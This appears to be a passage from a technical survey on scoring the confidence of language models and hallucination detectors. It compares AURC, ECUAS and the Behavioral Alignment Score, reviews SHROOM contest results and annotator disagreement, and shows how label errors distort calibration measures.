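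If four answers are ranked from most to least confident and only the third is wrong, accepting one, two, three and then four of them gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, for an AURC of 0.15. If only the most confident answer is wrong, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC gives confident errors too much weight. It proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all answers, which changes the two areas to 0.125 and 0.25.

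Both versions use confidence only to rank the answers, so confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give the same area as 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Detectors A and B from earlier sections each give all their verdicts a single confidence, so at any coverage a user can expect 20% of the accepted verdicts to be wrong. Both have an AURC of 0.2, although B is badly overconfident.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under the risk-coverage curve as the expected risk for a user whose target coverage is picked at random. The area therefore suits a team that can review a fixed number of cases, whatever their confidence scores. Flores and colleagues distinguish this team from one that decides each case on its own costs. The second team needs to compare a probability with a threshold, so the scale of the confidence scores matters.

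### Averaging over the cost of a rejection

Estienne and colleagues call their alternative the expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems (ECUAS). Accepting a wrong answer costs 1, accepting a right one costs 0, and rejecting an answer costs γ, which might be the price of asking a person. A user who trusts the stated confidence c expects accepting the answer to cost u = 1 − c, the uncertainty, and so accepts if u is at most γ and rejects otherwise.

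The score then averages the loss from these decisions over all useful values of γ, with a weight proportional to γⁿ⁻¹. The range stops at 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of possible answers, so the limit for a yes/no verdict is 1/2. Since u can't exceed this limit, users with a higher γ would never reject anything. A scaling constant sets the score of a system that is always maximally uncertain to 1.

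With two labels and n = 1, the weight is 8 for every γ between 0 and 1/2. Users with γ below u reject the verdict and pay γ. The others accept it and pay 0 if it is right or 1 if it is wrong. The average costs are

right verdict: 8 × u²/2 = 4u² = 4(1 − c)²

wrong verdict: 4u² + 8(1/2 − u) = 4(1 − u)² = 4c².

These are four times the Brier penalties for the same verdicts, so A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.784. Every member of the family is proper, because stating the true probability leads to the best decision at each γ and therefore on average.

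The parameter n determines which users count most:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 0.77 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| n = 1 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| n = 128 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

With n = 0, the weight is proportional to 1/γ, so the score mostly reflects users for whom a rejection does little harm compared with an error. These users reject all of A's verdicts but accept B's, including the two wrong ones, and B scores worse than C, which provides no information. With n = 128, nearly all the weight falls on users who accept almost everything. The score is then about twice the error rate, and the quality of the confidence estimates hardly affects it.

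For open-ended questions, Estienne and colleagues treat the number of possible answers as infinite. The ECUAS formula for n = 1 then simplifies to the Brier score of the answer confidence plus the error rate. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score, but its ECUAS is 1, the same as it would get by rejecting everything. This addresses one of the two extreme cases that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* raised against calibration error.

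### Rankings that depend on n and on the labels

Estienne and colleagues first tested the family on ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the large network VGG19 made fewer errors than the smaller ResNet20 but was more overconfident. They divided each score by the score of a system that always predicts the category frequencies. VGG19 did better at n = 1 (0.127 against 0.141) and worse at n = 0 (0.312 against 0.237). Recalibration cut VGG19's score at n = 0 to 0.180, slightly ahead of ResNet20's recalibrated 0.190. VGG19's AURC barely changed, from 0.0075 to 0.0081.

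They then tested seven language models on 455 trivia questions from TriviaQA and measured each model's confidence in three ways: the probability of the words it generated, the probability of "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, and a number the model stated. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stated confidence and word probabilities had almost the same AURC (0.024 and 0.025). At n = 0, stated confidence was much worse (0.462 against 0.272). At n = 128, it was slightly better, because the prompt asking for a number also produced slightly more accurate answers.

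The scores depended on the labels as much as on the formula. Every model's answer to 256 of the questions contained a reference answer word for word, and the researchers judged the answers to the other 199 by hand. They compared these labels with ones from Gemini 3 Flash, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. When the human labels replaced the automatic ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate with its stated confidence fell from 7.3% to 3.7%, a net difference of about 16 answers. Its score at n = 0 fell from 0.465 to 0.185, and the best of its three confidence methods also changed. This score penalizes confident errors heavily, and the same penalty applies when a grader wrongly rejects a confident, correct answer. A benchmark that uses n = 0 therefore needs labels with fewer errors than one that reports accuracy.

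### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, start from the previous section's penalty rule, with 1 point for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for a rejection. The user accepts whenever the stated confidence s is at least t. The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight. Only thresholds up to s contribute, which gives

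- s for a right answer
- s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong answer.

Higher is better. The maximum is 1, a user who rejects everything gets 0, and there is no minimum.

The paper's central claim is that only truthful confidence maximizes the expected score. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score at stated confidence s is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope in s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is positive when s is below p, zero when they are equal, and negative when s is above p.

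Overconfidence lowers the score more than underconfidence does, however. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.9 lowers the expected score by 0.40, while stating 0.1 lowers it by 0.11. The Brier and log scores penalise both equally. The asymmetry arises because underconfidence only makes users miss the benefit of a right answer, while overconfidence exposes them to penalties that grow without limit.

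Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on factual questions (SimpleQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition mathematics (AIME). On SimpleQA, two models looked almost identical under the usual measures:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| ECE | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| AURC | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| BAS | −2.97 | −1.26 |

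Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1. The same happened on AIME, where the two models had ECEs of 52.8% and 54.8% but scored −3.81 and −1.42. Their AURCs also differed there, so how confidence ranked the answers explains part of the gap in scores. The paper also gives an invented example of two models with equal ECE, but it calculates the average distance between each confidence and its outcome, which isn't ECE. Whether their actual ECEs are equal depends on the choice of bins, so the measured results are better evidence.

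All 12 models scored below 0 on SimpleQA, so someone who acted on their stated confidence would do worse, on average over the thresholds, than someone who accepted nothing. Recalibration with isotonic regression raised Llama's score from −2.97 to 0.02, so acting on its confidence was no longer worse than accepting nothing. But stating 19.4% for every answer would also score about 0.02, so the recalibrated confidence gave very little information about which answers were right.

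Because BAS has no minimum, one wrong result with near-certain confidence can dominate the score, as noted in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate the confidence of AI agents. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, so the worst possible score for an answer is −8.2. A model that is right 20% of the time and always reports maximum confidence would score −6.4 with this cap and −2.7 with a cap of 0.99. Published scores are comparable only if they use the same cap.

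### Equal weights are not neutral

BAS is equivalent to subtracting one member of the ECUAS family from 1. For open-ended answers, the ECUAS formula with n = 0 gives u for a right answer and u − ln u for a wrong one. Replacing u with 1 − s and subtracting the result from 1 gives the two BAS formulas exactly.

This is surprising, because BAS weights all thresholds equally and ECUAS does so only at n = 1. The two scores measure cost in different units. ECUAS fixes the cost of an error at 1 and varies the cost of rejecting, γ. BAS fixes the benefit of a right answer over a rejection at 1 and varies the penalty for an error, which is 1 at t = 0.5 and 99 at t = 0.99. Equal weights in BAS therefore correspond to weights of 1/γ in ECUAS. So Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues recommend the same setting as the default for general leaderboards that Estienne and colleagues recommend when a wrong answer would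 have severe consequences.

Both scores assume that users treat the stated confidence as accurate and choose the best action for their own costs. Estienne and colleagues accept that their metrics may be inappropriate for a user who plans to tune the threshold on labelled data and does not need interpretable confidence. AURC's insensitivity to the scale of the confidence values is reasonable for that user.

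The papers disagree more about who should set the weights. Estienne and colleagues leave the choice of n to whoever knows the application. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues want one standard setting for leaderboards, with other weights for safety-critical uses. When they gave more weight to strict thresholds, GPT-4o's score on AIME fell from −5.06 to −13.61, while DeepSeek-R1's fell only from 0.45 to 0.33. A standard setting prevents developers from choosing weights that favor their own models, but it can't suit every user.

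Flores and colleagues suggest a compromise for yes/no classifiers, in which experts choose a plausible range of thresholds and the score averages only over that range. They were responding to a medical critique that objected that the Brier score counts cost ratios no clinician would consider. The choice of range can determine whether two detectors score differently. If a released hallucination costs 1, then for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2, A's decisions cost an average of 0.063 more per output than a perfect detector's, and B's cost 0.1 more. For thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8, both cost an average of 0.1 more, and B's overconfidence has no effect.

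The harm from an error also varies between questions from the same user. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own penalty L for a wrong answer. Language models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a mistake would do the most and the least harm, and human annotators checked a selection. A right answer earns 1 and an unnecessary refusal loses 2, so answering is best when the chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(L + 1). When L is 10, that threshold is 73%.

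GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, but Gemini had the higher overall score, UtilityAUC, at 0.82 against 0.73. This is partly because half the questions have no proper answer, and Gemini declined 92% of those while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 62%. UtilityAUC accounts for costs that AURC ignores, but like AURC, it uses only the order of the confidence values.

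### The same average as a training reward

In December 2025, Wu, Liu and colleagues used an average over thresholds to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics. They first tried telling the model a random threshold with each problem and penalizing errors accordingly. The threshold hardly affected how often the model refused, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty.

Wu, Liu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence p and rewarded it with the average over all thresholds. With equal weights, the reward is 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, which is 1 minus ECUAS at n = 1 for open-ended answers. They weighted the thresholds equally, as BAS does, but measured outcomes on a bounded scale, so their reward is Brier-type instead of logarithmic.

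On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, this model got 39.5% right, compared with 36.1% for a version trained only to be correct. The Brier score of its confidence was 0.161, compared with 0.518 for the other version, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. GPT-5 got 68% right, but its AUROC was 0.71. Some of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70. The calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which is still very high, and only 6% of answers were right.

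Good confidence values don't ensure that a model will decline when it should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models the penalty for an error and raised it step by step. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but they kept answering, and their scores on hard questions collapsed. ECUAS and BAS apply the accept-or-reject rule on the user's behalf, so a good score shows only that someone else could use the model's confidence to make good decisions.

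### How sure are models when they are wrong?

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested one leading model from each of six companies in September 2026. The models searched a synthetic collection of finance and insurance documents, answered 41 questions three times each, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. When irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence, the models gave 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72%) with a confidence of at least 80, and only 15 with a confidence below 50.

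The exact share is uncertain because it leaves out 14 wrong answers without a numerical confidence, and because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their wording. Provisional regrading lowers the share to about half. The models also got no credit for abstaining, so the audit doesn't show whether they would have abstained if that had been an option.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 81% of those were right. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max gave 76 answers that confidence, and 93% were right. All ten of its answers below 60 were wrong. If every answer had the average confidence of its group, BAS would be about 0.18 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.48 for Qwen3.8-Max, even though GPT-5.6 Sol was right more often (79% against 74%). With ECUAS at n = 1, they would score almost the same, 0.41 and 0.40. Sánchez considers the sample too small to rank the models,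 but these figures show how the choice of weights could change their order.

### From answers to detectors

Neither the ECUAS paper nor the BAS paper tests a separate hallucination detector. To apply their scores to one, an evaluator has to check whether the detector's verdict matches the benchmark's label, instead of whether the answer is right, and use confidence in the verdict instead of confidence in the answer. Rejecting then means ignoring the verdict and sending the output to a person.

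Verdict confidence never falls below 0.5, so the calculation should use K = 2. The published form of BAS also averages over thresholds below 0.5, where the user accepts every verdict. Those thresholds add a reward for accuracy that doesn't depend on confidence, and starting the average at 0.5 removes that reward.

A harder problem is that a detector makes two kinds of error. Both scores, as their authors tested them, charge the same for every wrong answer, but a missed hallucination may do far more harm than a false alarm. The general form of ECUAS allows different costs. Suppose a team can release an output, discard it or send it to a person, and that releasing a hallucination costs 1 while discarding a sound output costs 0.1:

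| Hallucination probability p | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of discarding | Worth a person's time if a check costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Both rows have a verdict confidence of 0.8, and the best action in both is to discard the output, but a check is worth four times as much in the first row as in the second. Confidence without the label can't distinguish the two cases, so a benchmark has to collect p itself.

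Some teams can only release an output or send it to a person for checking. For them, a flag means the output goes to a person, and there is no separate verdict to reject. The ordinary Brier or log score of p is enough for these teams because each averages over the possible ratios between the cost of a check and the cost of a released hallucination.

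## Should a detector's confidence match the share of people who see a hallucination?

Earlier sections treated each label as either 0 or 1, but annotators often disagree about the same output. Benchmark designers therefore have to choose whether a detector's probability should predict the majority label or the annotator share, which is the fraction of annotators who marked the output as a hallucination. If three of five annotators mark an output, the majority label is 1 and the annotator share is 0.6. The SHROOM contests have compared detectors' probabilities with annotator shares since 2024.

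### How SHROOM scored its contestants

For the first contest, Mickus and colleagues collected 4,000 outputs: 1,500 machine translations, 1,500 dictionary-style definitions and 1,000 paraphrases. Five people, recruited through a paid research platform, judged each output, answering yes or no to whether it contained only information that a reference text supported. One aim was to find out whether hallucination is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree.

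The annotators split three to two on 29–32% of the outputs, depending on the part of the dataset. In one example, the verdict depends on whether "cigarette" can mean anything people smoke or only a tobacco product.

The organisers ranked teams by accuracy against the majority label and broke ties by what they called calibration, the Spearman correlation between a system's probabilities and the share of annotators who marked a hallucination. Spearman correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers agree in rank order, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

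These results come from the track on which teams had no access to the models that wrote the outputs:

| Team | Accuracy | Rank correlation with annotator share |
|---|---|---|
| Halu-NLP (first place) | 0.847 | 0.770 |
| HaRMoNEE | 0.814 | 0.626 |
| AMEX AI LABS | 0.813 | 0.728 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.697 | 0.403 |
| Skoltech | 0.684 | 0.674 |
| CAISA | 0.677 | −0.430 |

HaRMoNEE and AMEX AI LABS differed in accuracy by one or two test outputs, but AMEX's probabilities correlated much more strongly with the share of annotators who saw a hallucination. HaRMoNEE still ranked higher because correlation was used only to break ties. Skoltech's labels were slightly less accurate than the baseline's, but its probabilities ordered the outputs much better, which suggests a badly chosen threshold.

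CAISA labelled two thirds of the outputs correctly, but its probabilities tended to fall as the share of annotators who saw a hallucination rose. Mickus and colleagues don't explain this. A team would get such a result if it submitted its confidence in each label instead of the probability of a hallucination, because outputs it confidently labelled as free of hallucinations would then get high numbers.

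### Does the second measure add anything?

Teams with higher accuracy also tended to have a higher rank correlation, with a Spearman correlation between the two measures of 0.909 on this track and 0.949 on the other. A benchmark designer might conclude that the rank correlation is nearly redundant.

Much of this agreement comes from the weaker systems. Both measures use the same five votes, so a system that does little better than guessing does badly on both. Among the ten most accurate teams, the correlation between the two measures is only about 0.5 on the first track and below 0.4 on the second. Ten teams are too few for a precise estimate, but using both measures seems to add more information when the systems are good.

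Accuracy also provides little information about good systems if annotators are almost evenly split on the labels. The most accurate systems misclassified 15–19% of the outputs. Mickus and colleagues point out that a system would do about this well if it judged the clearer outputs correctly and guessed on the 30% where annotators split three to two, since 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. They don't report accuracy separately for the split outputs, so this is only a possible explanation.

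Even a perfect rank correlation between a detector's probabilities and the annotator shares would not make calibration redundant, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the outputs. Detectors A and B from earlier sections would tie on it, since they put the outputs in the same order. Suppose six outputs have annotator shares of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a detector gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95. Its rank correlation is 1, although it gives a 90% probability to an output that nobody marked as a hallucination.

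SHROOM's "calibration" score measures discrimination on graded labels rather than calibration. It still adds to AUROC, which needs yes/no labels and so can't capture whether a detector ranks an output that all five annotators marked as a hallucination above one that only three marked.

### Scoring a probability against split labels

The Brier score can use the annotator share directly. Score the probability p against each annotator's vote and average the penalties. If the annotator share is s, the algebra of the earlier proof gives an average of

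(p − s)² + s(1 − s).

The second term depends only on the annotators, so the best probability for a detector to give is s. In the six-output example, the average of (p − s)² is 0.29 for the detector with perfect rank correlation and 0 for a detector whose probabilities equal the shares.

The choice of target can reverse a comparison. Suppose three of five annotators mark an output:

| Stated p | Penalty against the majority label | Average penalty over the five annotators |
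|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

The share of annotators who would mark an output as a hallucination differs from the chance that a majority of a panel would. If 60% of all possible annotators would mark it, a random panel of five has a 68% chance of producing a majority for "hallucination". If 80% would mark it, the chance is 94%. A detector that correctly predicts the share is therefore underconfident about the majority label.

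*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) measured how large this effect can be. The paper used a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences was related, for example whether the second followed from the first. The dataset's creators had picked pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed. Baan and colleagues scored an "oracle" whose confidence in each label is the exact share of annotators who chose it. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is 75%, giving it an ECE of 0.25. An ordinary trained classifier with an accuracy of 74% had a lower ECE, 0.14.

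Temperature scaling cut the classifier's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the annotators' label distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues conclude that calibration to the majority label is the wrong goal where people inherently disagree.

The oracle's ECE still correctly reflects underconfidence about the majority label, because the oracle is always right about that label but only 75% confident. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes between a probability that expresses how likely the model is to be right and one that expresses what share of people would give each answer. One number can't generally do both, so benchmark designers have to tell developers which one they will score.

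Baan and colleagues recommend measuring the distance between the detector's distribution and the human one. For a yes/no label, this is |p − s|, where p is the detector's confidence and s is the share of people who mark the output as a hallucination. They call this distance a proper scoring rule. That is true if s is the share in the whole population, but if s comes from a small panel, a detector can score better by rounding its confidence, as with the absolute error in an earlier section. Suppose 10% of people would mark an output. In 59% of random panels of five, nobody marks it, so stating 0 gives an expected distance of 0.100, while stating the true 0.1 gives 0.118.

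A looser test, checking only whether a detector is unsure about the outputs that divide people, would miss some errors about which view the majority holds. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) shows how this can happen. If 20% of people would mark an output and a model predicts 80%, the model gets the amount of disagreement exactly right but the majority view wrong.

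### How much five annotators can show

If a share q of all possible annotators would mark an output, the share in a random panel of n has a standard deviation of

√(q(1 − q)/n).

For q = 0.5, the standard error of the observed share is 0.22 with five annotators and 0.05 with 100, the number in the data that Baan and colleagues used. With only five annotators, a divisive output often looks clear. When people in general are evenly divided, at least four of the five will agree with each other 37.5% of the time.

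This noise matters less for comparing detectors than for judging individual probabilities. It raises the expected value of (p − s)² by q(1 − q)/n for every detector, so it doesn't favour any of them. Given enough outputs, a benchmark could rank detectors by Brier score with only one randomly chosen annotator per output. But when three of five annotators mark an output, we can't tell whether a detector's confidence of 0.7 is too high for it.

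The noise also keeps a perfect detector from reaching a perfect score, so a benchmark needs an estimate of the best achievable score. Baan and colleagues estimated this by drawing 20 of the 100 votes for each item and scoring the resulting shares as if they were a classifier's predictions. The real classifier's errors were much larger than those of the 20-vote samples, so sampling noise can't explain most of them.

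### From whole outputs to spans of text

In the 2025 contest, Mu-SHROOM, systems marked the hallucinated parts of model answers in 14 languages and received two scores. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. If the annotators mark ten characters and the system marks eight of these plus two others, the IoU is 8/12, or 0.67. The second score is the correlation between the probability the system gives each character of being hallucinated and the share of annotators who marked that character.

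Some teams tried to reproduce the annotators' disagreement by building a panel of models. In *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025) had one language model pick out suspicious passages and three others give each passage a probability. The system averaged the probabilities and kept passages at 0.7 or above, a threshold the team chose on validation data. It came first in Arabic (IoU 0.67, correlation 0.65) and Basque (IoU 0.61, correlation 0.62). In Swedish it came second with an IoU of 0.64 but a correlation of only 0.42, so a system can locate hallucinated text well without matching how many people marked each part.

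In English, the same team came sixth of 44, with 0.53 and 0.52. Hikal and colleagues suggest that this was because the annotators, up to 12 per English answer, were inconsistent, but they did not test this explanation. The number of annotators alone is unlikely to be the cause, since a larger panel gives a more precise estimate of the share of people who see a hallucination.

*CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a similar system, in which several models with different roles annotate each answer in parallel to simulate a crowd. A panel of models can be a poor substitute for people if the models make the same mistakes, as the decision models in an earlier section often did on logical contradictions. The CCNU team lists better handling of disagreement as future work.

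After SHROOM-CAP, a 2025 contest on scientific text, the series turned to images. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 27 teams looked for errors in responses to questions about pictures, in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Systems gave a probability for each character and assigned each hallucinated span to one of five types, such as invented objects or wrong counts. The organisers scored systems by IoU, the Spearman correlation within each response, and a version of that correlation that also requires the right type.

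The team TÜRKSAT had the highest correlation in English, 0.55, and vroom-vroom led in the other three languages with 0.56 to 0.61. These leads are uncertain. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the English test set and ranked teams by the correlation that includes the type, the 95% interval for TÜRKSAT's rank ran from first to tenth.

Vázquez and colleagues write that the correlation rewards "well-calibrated confidence profiles", but it has the same limitation as SHROOM's original measure. It also compares characters only within one response. If every annotator marks one phrase and nothing else, a detector that gives that phrase a confidence of 0.02 and the rest of the response 0.01 gets a perfect score.

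The correlation is undefined for responses that no annotator marked, so the organisers give 1 to a system that also marks nothing and 0 to any other. A detector that gives one phrase a 2% probability therefore scores 0, the same as one that gives it 98%. IoU has a related problem, because it counts every character with a probability above 0 as marked. Suppose annotators mark 20 characters in a response of 100. A detector that gives those characters 0.99 and the other 80 a probability of 0.01 has an IoU of 0.20, but rounding the 0.01s down to 0 would raise it to 1. Both rules give developers a reason to replace small probabilities with zeros.

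The scores also reward systems for marking nothing. A baseline that never marks anything scores 0.16 in English and 0.26 in Chinese, because those are the shares of responses in which annotators marked no hallucination. Across the four languages, annotators left 15.5–25.5% of responses unmarked, while systems left 30.7–46.0% unmarked. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't properly assess the decision to mark nothing and suggest adding a separate measure for it.

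### Is disagreement information or error?

Scoring a detector against the share of annotators who see a hallucination makes sense only if that share is worth predicting. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that variation between annotators reflects real differences in how people see a case, and that a model that assigns certainty to an ambiguous case misrepresents reality. On this view, a majority vote discards information. Mickus and colleagues take a similar view of hallucinations, concluding from SHROOM that they are a matter of degree.

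An older approach assumes that each case has one true label, which annotators sometimes get wrong. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) traces it to Dawid and Skene (1979), whose method estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* also assumes one true label. Its annotators compared 900 answers with reference answers and could consult outside sources if the reference answers weren't enough to decide. The benchmark used one annotator's labels as the truth and a second annotator's only to check their reliability. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

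SHROOM's split votes could reflect either ambiguous outputs or annotator error. Suppose every output has a true label and each annotator independently gets it wrong 22% of the time. Panels of five would then split three to two on 29% of outputs, about as often as they did in SHROOM, even though no output was ambiguous. The majority would be wrong on about 7% of outputs. Mickus and colleagues caution that a larger panel might have produced clearer verdicts.

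To check for careless work, they read 200 annotations, half from randomly chosen annotators and half from the five fastest, and could reconstruct a reason for every one. This makes random clicking unlikely, but annotators who had a reason could still be wrong.

The data for SHROOM-Visions offers some evidence that disagreement among annotators depends on the response they are judging. It includes 1,600 responses in which people deliberately wrote errors, and annotators agreed more about these than about errors from models. If carelessness were the only cause of disagreement, and equally common for every response, agreement should have been about the same for both. But deliberate errors may be easier to notice, so the result doesn't show that the models' errors were ambiguous.

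Both causes are probably present in most datasets. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating all variation as meaningful when some of it is noise. It cites research showing that annotators can choose the same label for different reasons, so they may disagree even when their vote is unanimous. A benchmark could try to separate noise from signal by showing annotators the relevant evidence and each other's reasons, then asking them again. Disagreement that disappears was probably due to error. If people still disagree about whether "cigarette" implies tobacco, looking up more facts won't settle it.

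The share of annotators who see a hallucination is a better target for questions of wording and support than for questions with a checkable answer. Suppose an answer repeats a popular misconception and only one of five annotators recognises it as false. Averaged over the five annotators' labels, a detector that correctly gives the answer a 0.99 probability of hallucination gets a Brier penalty of 0.78, while one that gives it 0.2 gets 0.16. Adding annotators wouldn't fix this, because it would only measure more precisely how many people believe the misconception.

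## Do calibration-aware scores agree with human judgement?

"Validated against human judgement" can describe three results. People may agree with a benchmark's labels, they may rank outputs or detectors in the same order as its score, or their confidence may be miscalibrated in the same cases as a model's. Most of the evidence is about agreement with labels. Almost nobody has tested whether people would rank detectors the way a calibration-aware score does.

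### Would people give the same labels?

Many question-answering benchmarks label an answer automatically by comparing it with a short reference answer. A common rule counts any answer with a ROUGE-L word-overlap score below 0.3 as a hallucination. If the reference is "1813", the correct answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 0.15 and counts as a hallucination, because 11 of its 12 words aren't in the reference. If the reference is "24 episodes", the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and passes.

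Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) give both examples in *The Illusion of Progress*, where they also tested the rule against human judgement. Three volunteers labelled 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to real Google search questions as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and agreed well with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.80). People agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. Both methods caught 96% of the hallucinations.

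These figures don't apply to answers in general, because the researchers picked cases where ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. But the sample must also have included cases where they agreed, although the paper's appendix suggests otherwise. If each method caught 96% of the hallucinations, they must have agreed on at least 91% of them.

The researchers then rescored existing detectors with GPT-4o-mini's labels. Among these, perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's own words are under its predictions, had the largest drop. On Mistral's answers to the same set of search questions, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides the difference by the lower AUROC. Relative to the original AUROC, the drop is 31%.

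The ranking of the six detectors also changed, with semantic entropy moving from fourth to first. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.93 with the ROUGE labels and 0.63 with the new labels, so the ROUGE labels had raised the scores of detectors that track answer length. The changes were mostly smaller for Llama-3.1-8B. On its answers to the search questions, semantic entropy's AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.74.

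Labels from a language model can also be badly wrong if its instructions don't match the benchmark's definition. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* gave seven models two sets of instructions and compared their labels with human judgements of factual correctness. When GPT-5.4 had to flag anything that the reference answer didn't support, its kappa with the human labels was between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. When it had to flag only contradictions and false claims, its kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 0.69 with either set, so the first set produced very different labels from two leading models.

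### How wrong labels distort calibration measures

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues measured AUROC and a related ranking score, but not calibration. Their label counts show how much the choice of labels could affect calibration. Mistral answered 39.0% of the search questions correctly according to GPT-4o-mini, but only 7.8% according to ROUGE. The hallucination rate is therefore 61.0% with GPT-4o-mini's labels and 92.2% with ROUGE's. The next table shows how this difference would affect two uninformative detectors that each give every answer the same probability.

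| | ECE, GPT-4o-mini labels | ECE, ROUGE labels | Brier score, GPT-4o-mini labels | Brier score, ROUGE labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 0.61 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.238 | 0.169 |
| Always states 0.922 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.335 | 0.072 |

If GPT-4o-mini's labels are right, the ROUGE labels put the detectors in the wrong order on both measures. The ROUGE labels also improve the first detector's Brier score, because outcomes are less uncertain when 92% of them are the same, even though they make its calibration look much worse. More informative detectors are affected too. ECE is at least the gap between a detector's average probability and the hallucination rate, and the two sets of labels give different hallucination rates, so no detector can have an ECE below 0.156 on both.

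Label errors can also change a ranking when they are rarer and equally common in both directions. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give the general formula. Let a be the chance that an annotator marks a sound output as hallucinated, and b the chance that the annotator marks a hallucinated one. If a share m of the outputs with a given score really contain a hallucination, the labels will show a share of

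a + (b − a) × m.

With 10% of labels wrong in each direction, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, so a true rate of 0.8 appears as 0.74 and a true rate of 0.2 as 0.26. For detectors A, B and C from earlier sections, on a large collection with the same hallucination rates as the original ten outputs, this gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, correct labels | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| ECE, 10% of labels wrong | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0 |
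| Brier score, correct labels | 0.16 | 0.196 | 0.25 |
| Brier score, 10% of labels wrong | 0.196 | 0.255 | 0.25 |

A is perfectly calibrated but now looks overconfident. B scores worse than the uninformative C. A version of A that output 0.74 and 0.26 would get the best score, although it would be underconfident about the true outcomes.

Hanada and Futami point out that neither labelling more outputs nor taking a majority vote generally removes this bias. Their correction replaces each label y (1 or 0) with (y − a)/(b − a), which here turns 1 into 1.125 and 0 into −0.125. Among the outputs that A scores at 0.8, the corrected labels average 0.8 again. When the error rates are unknown, the method estimates them from how often annotators agree, assuming their mistakes are independent.

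The correction also assumes that the error rates don't depend on the detector's score. ROUGE probably violates this assumption, because it mislabels long correct answers and some detectors' scores depend heavily on length. EigenScore, one such detector, had a correlation of 0.89 with length for Mistral. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a correction that needs only the average label error in each bin. A team could estimate that error by having people recheck a few labels from every bin.

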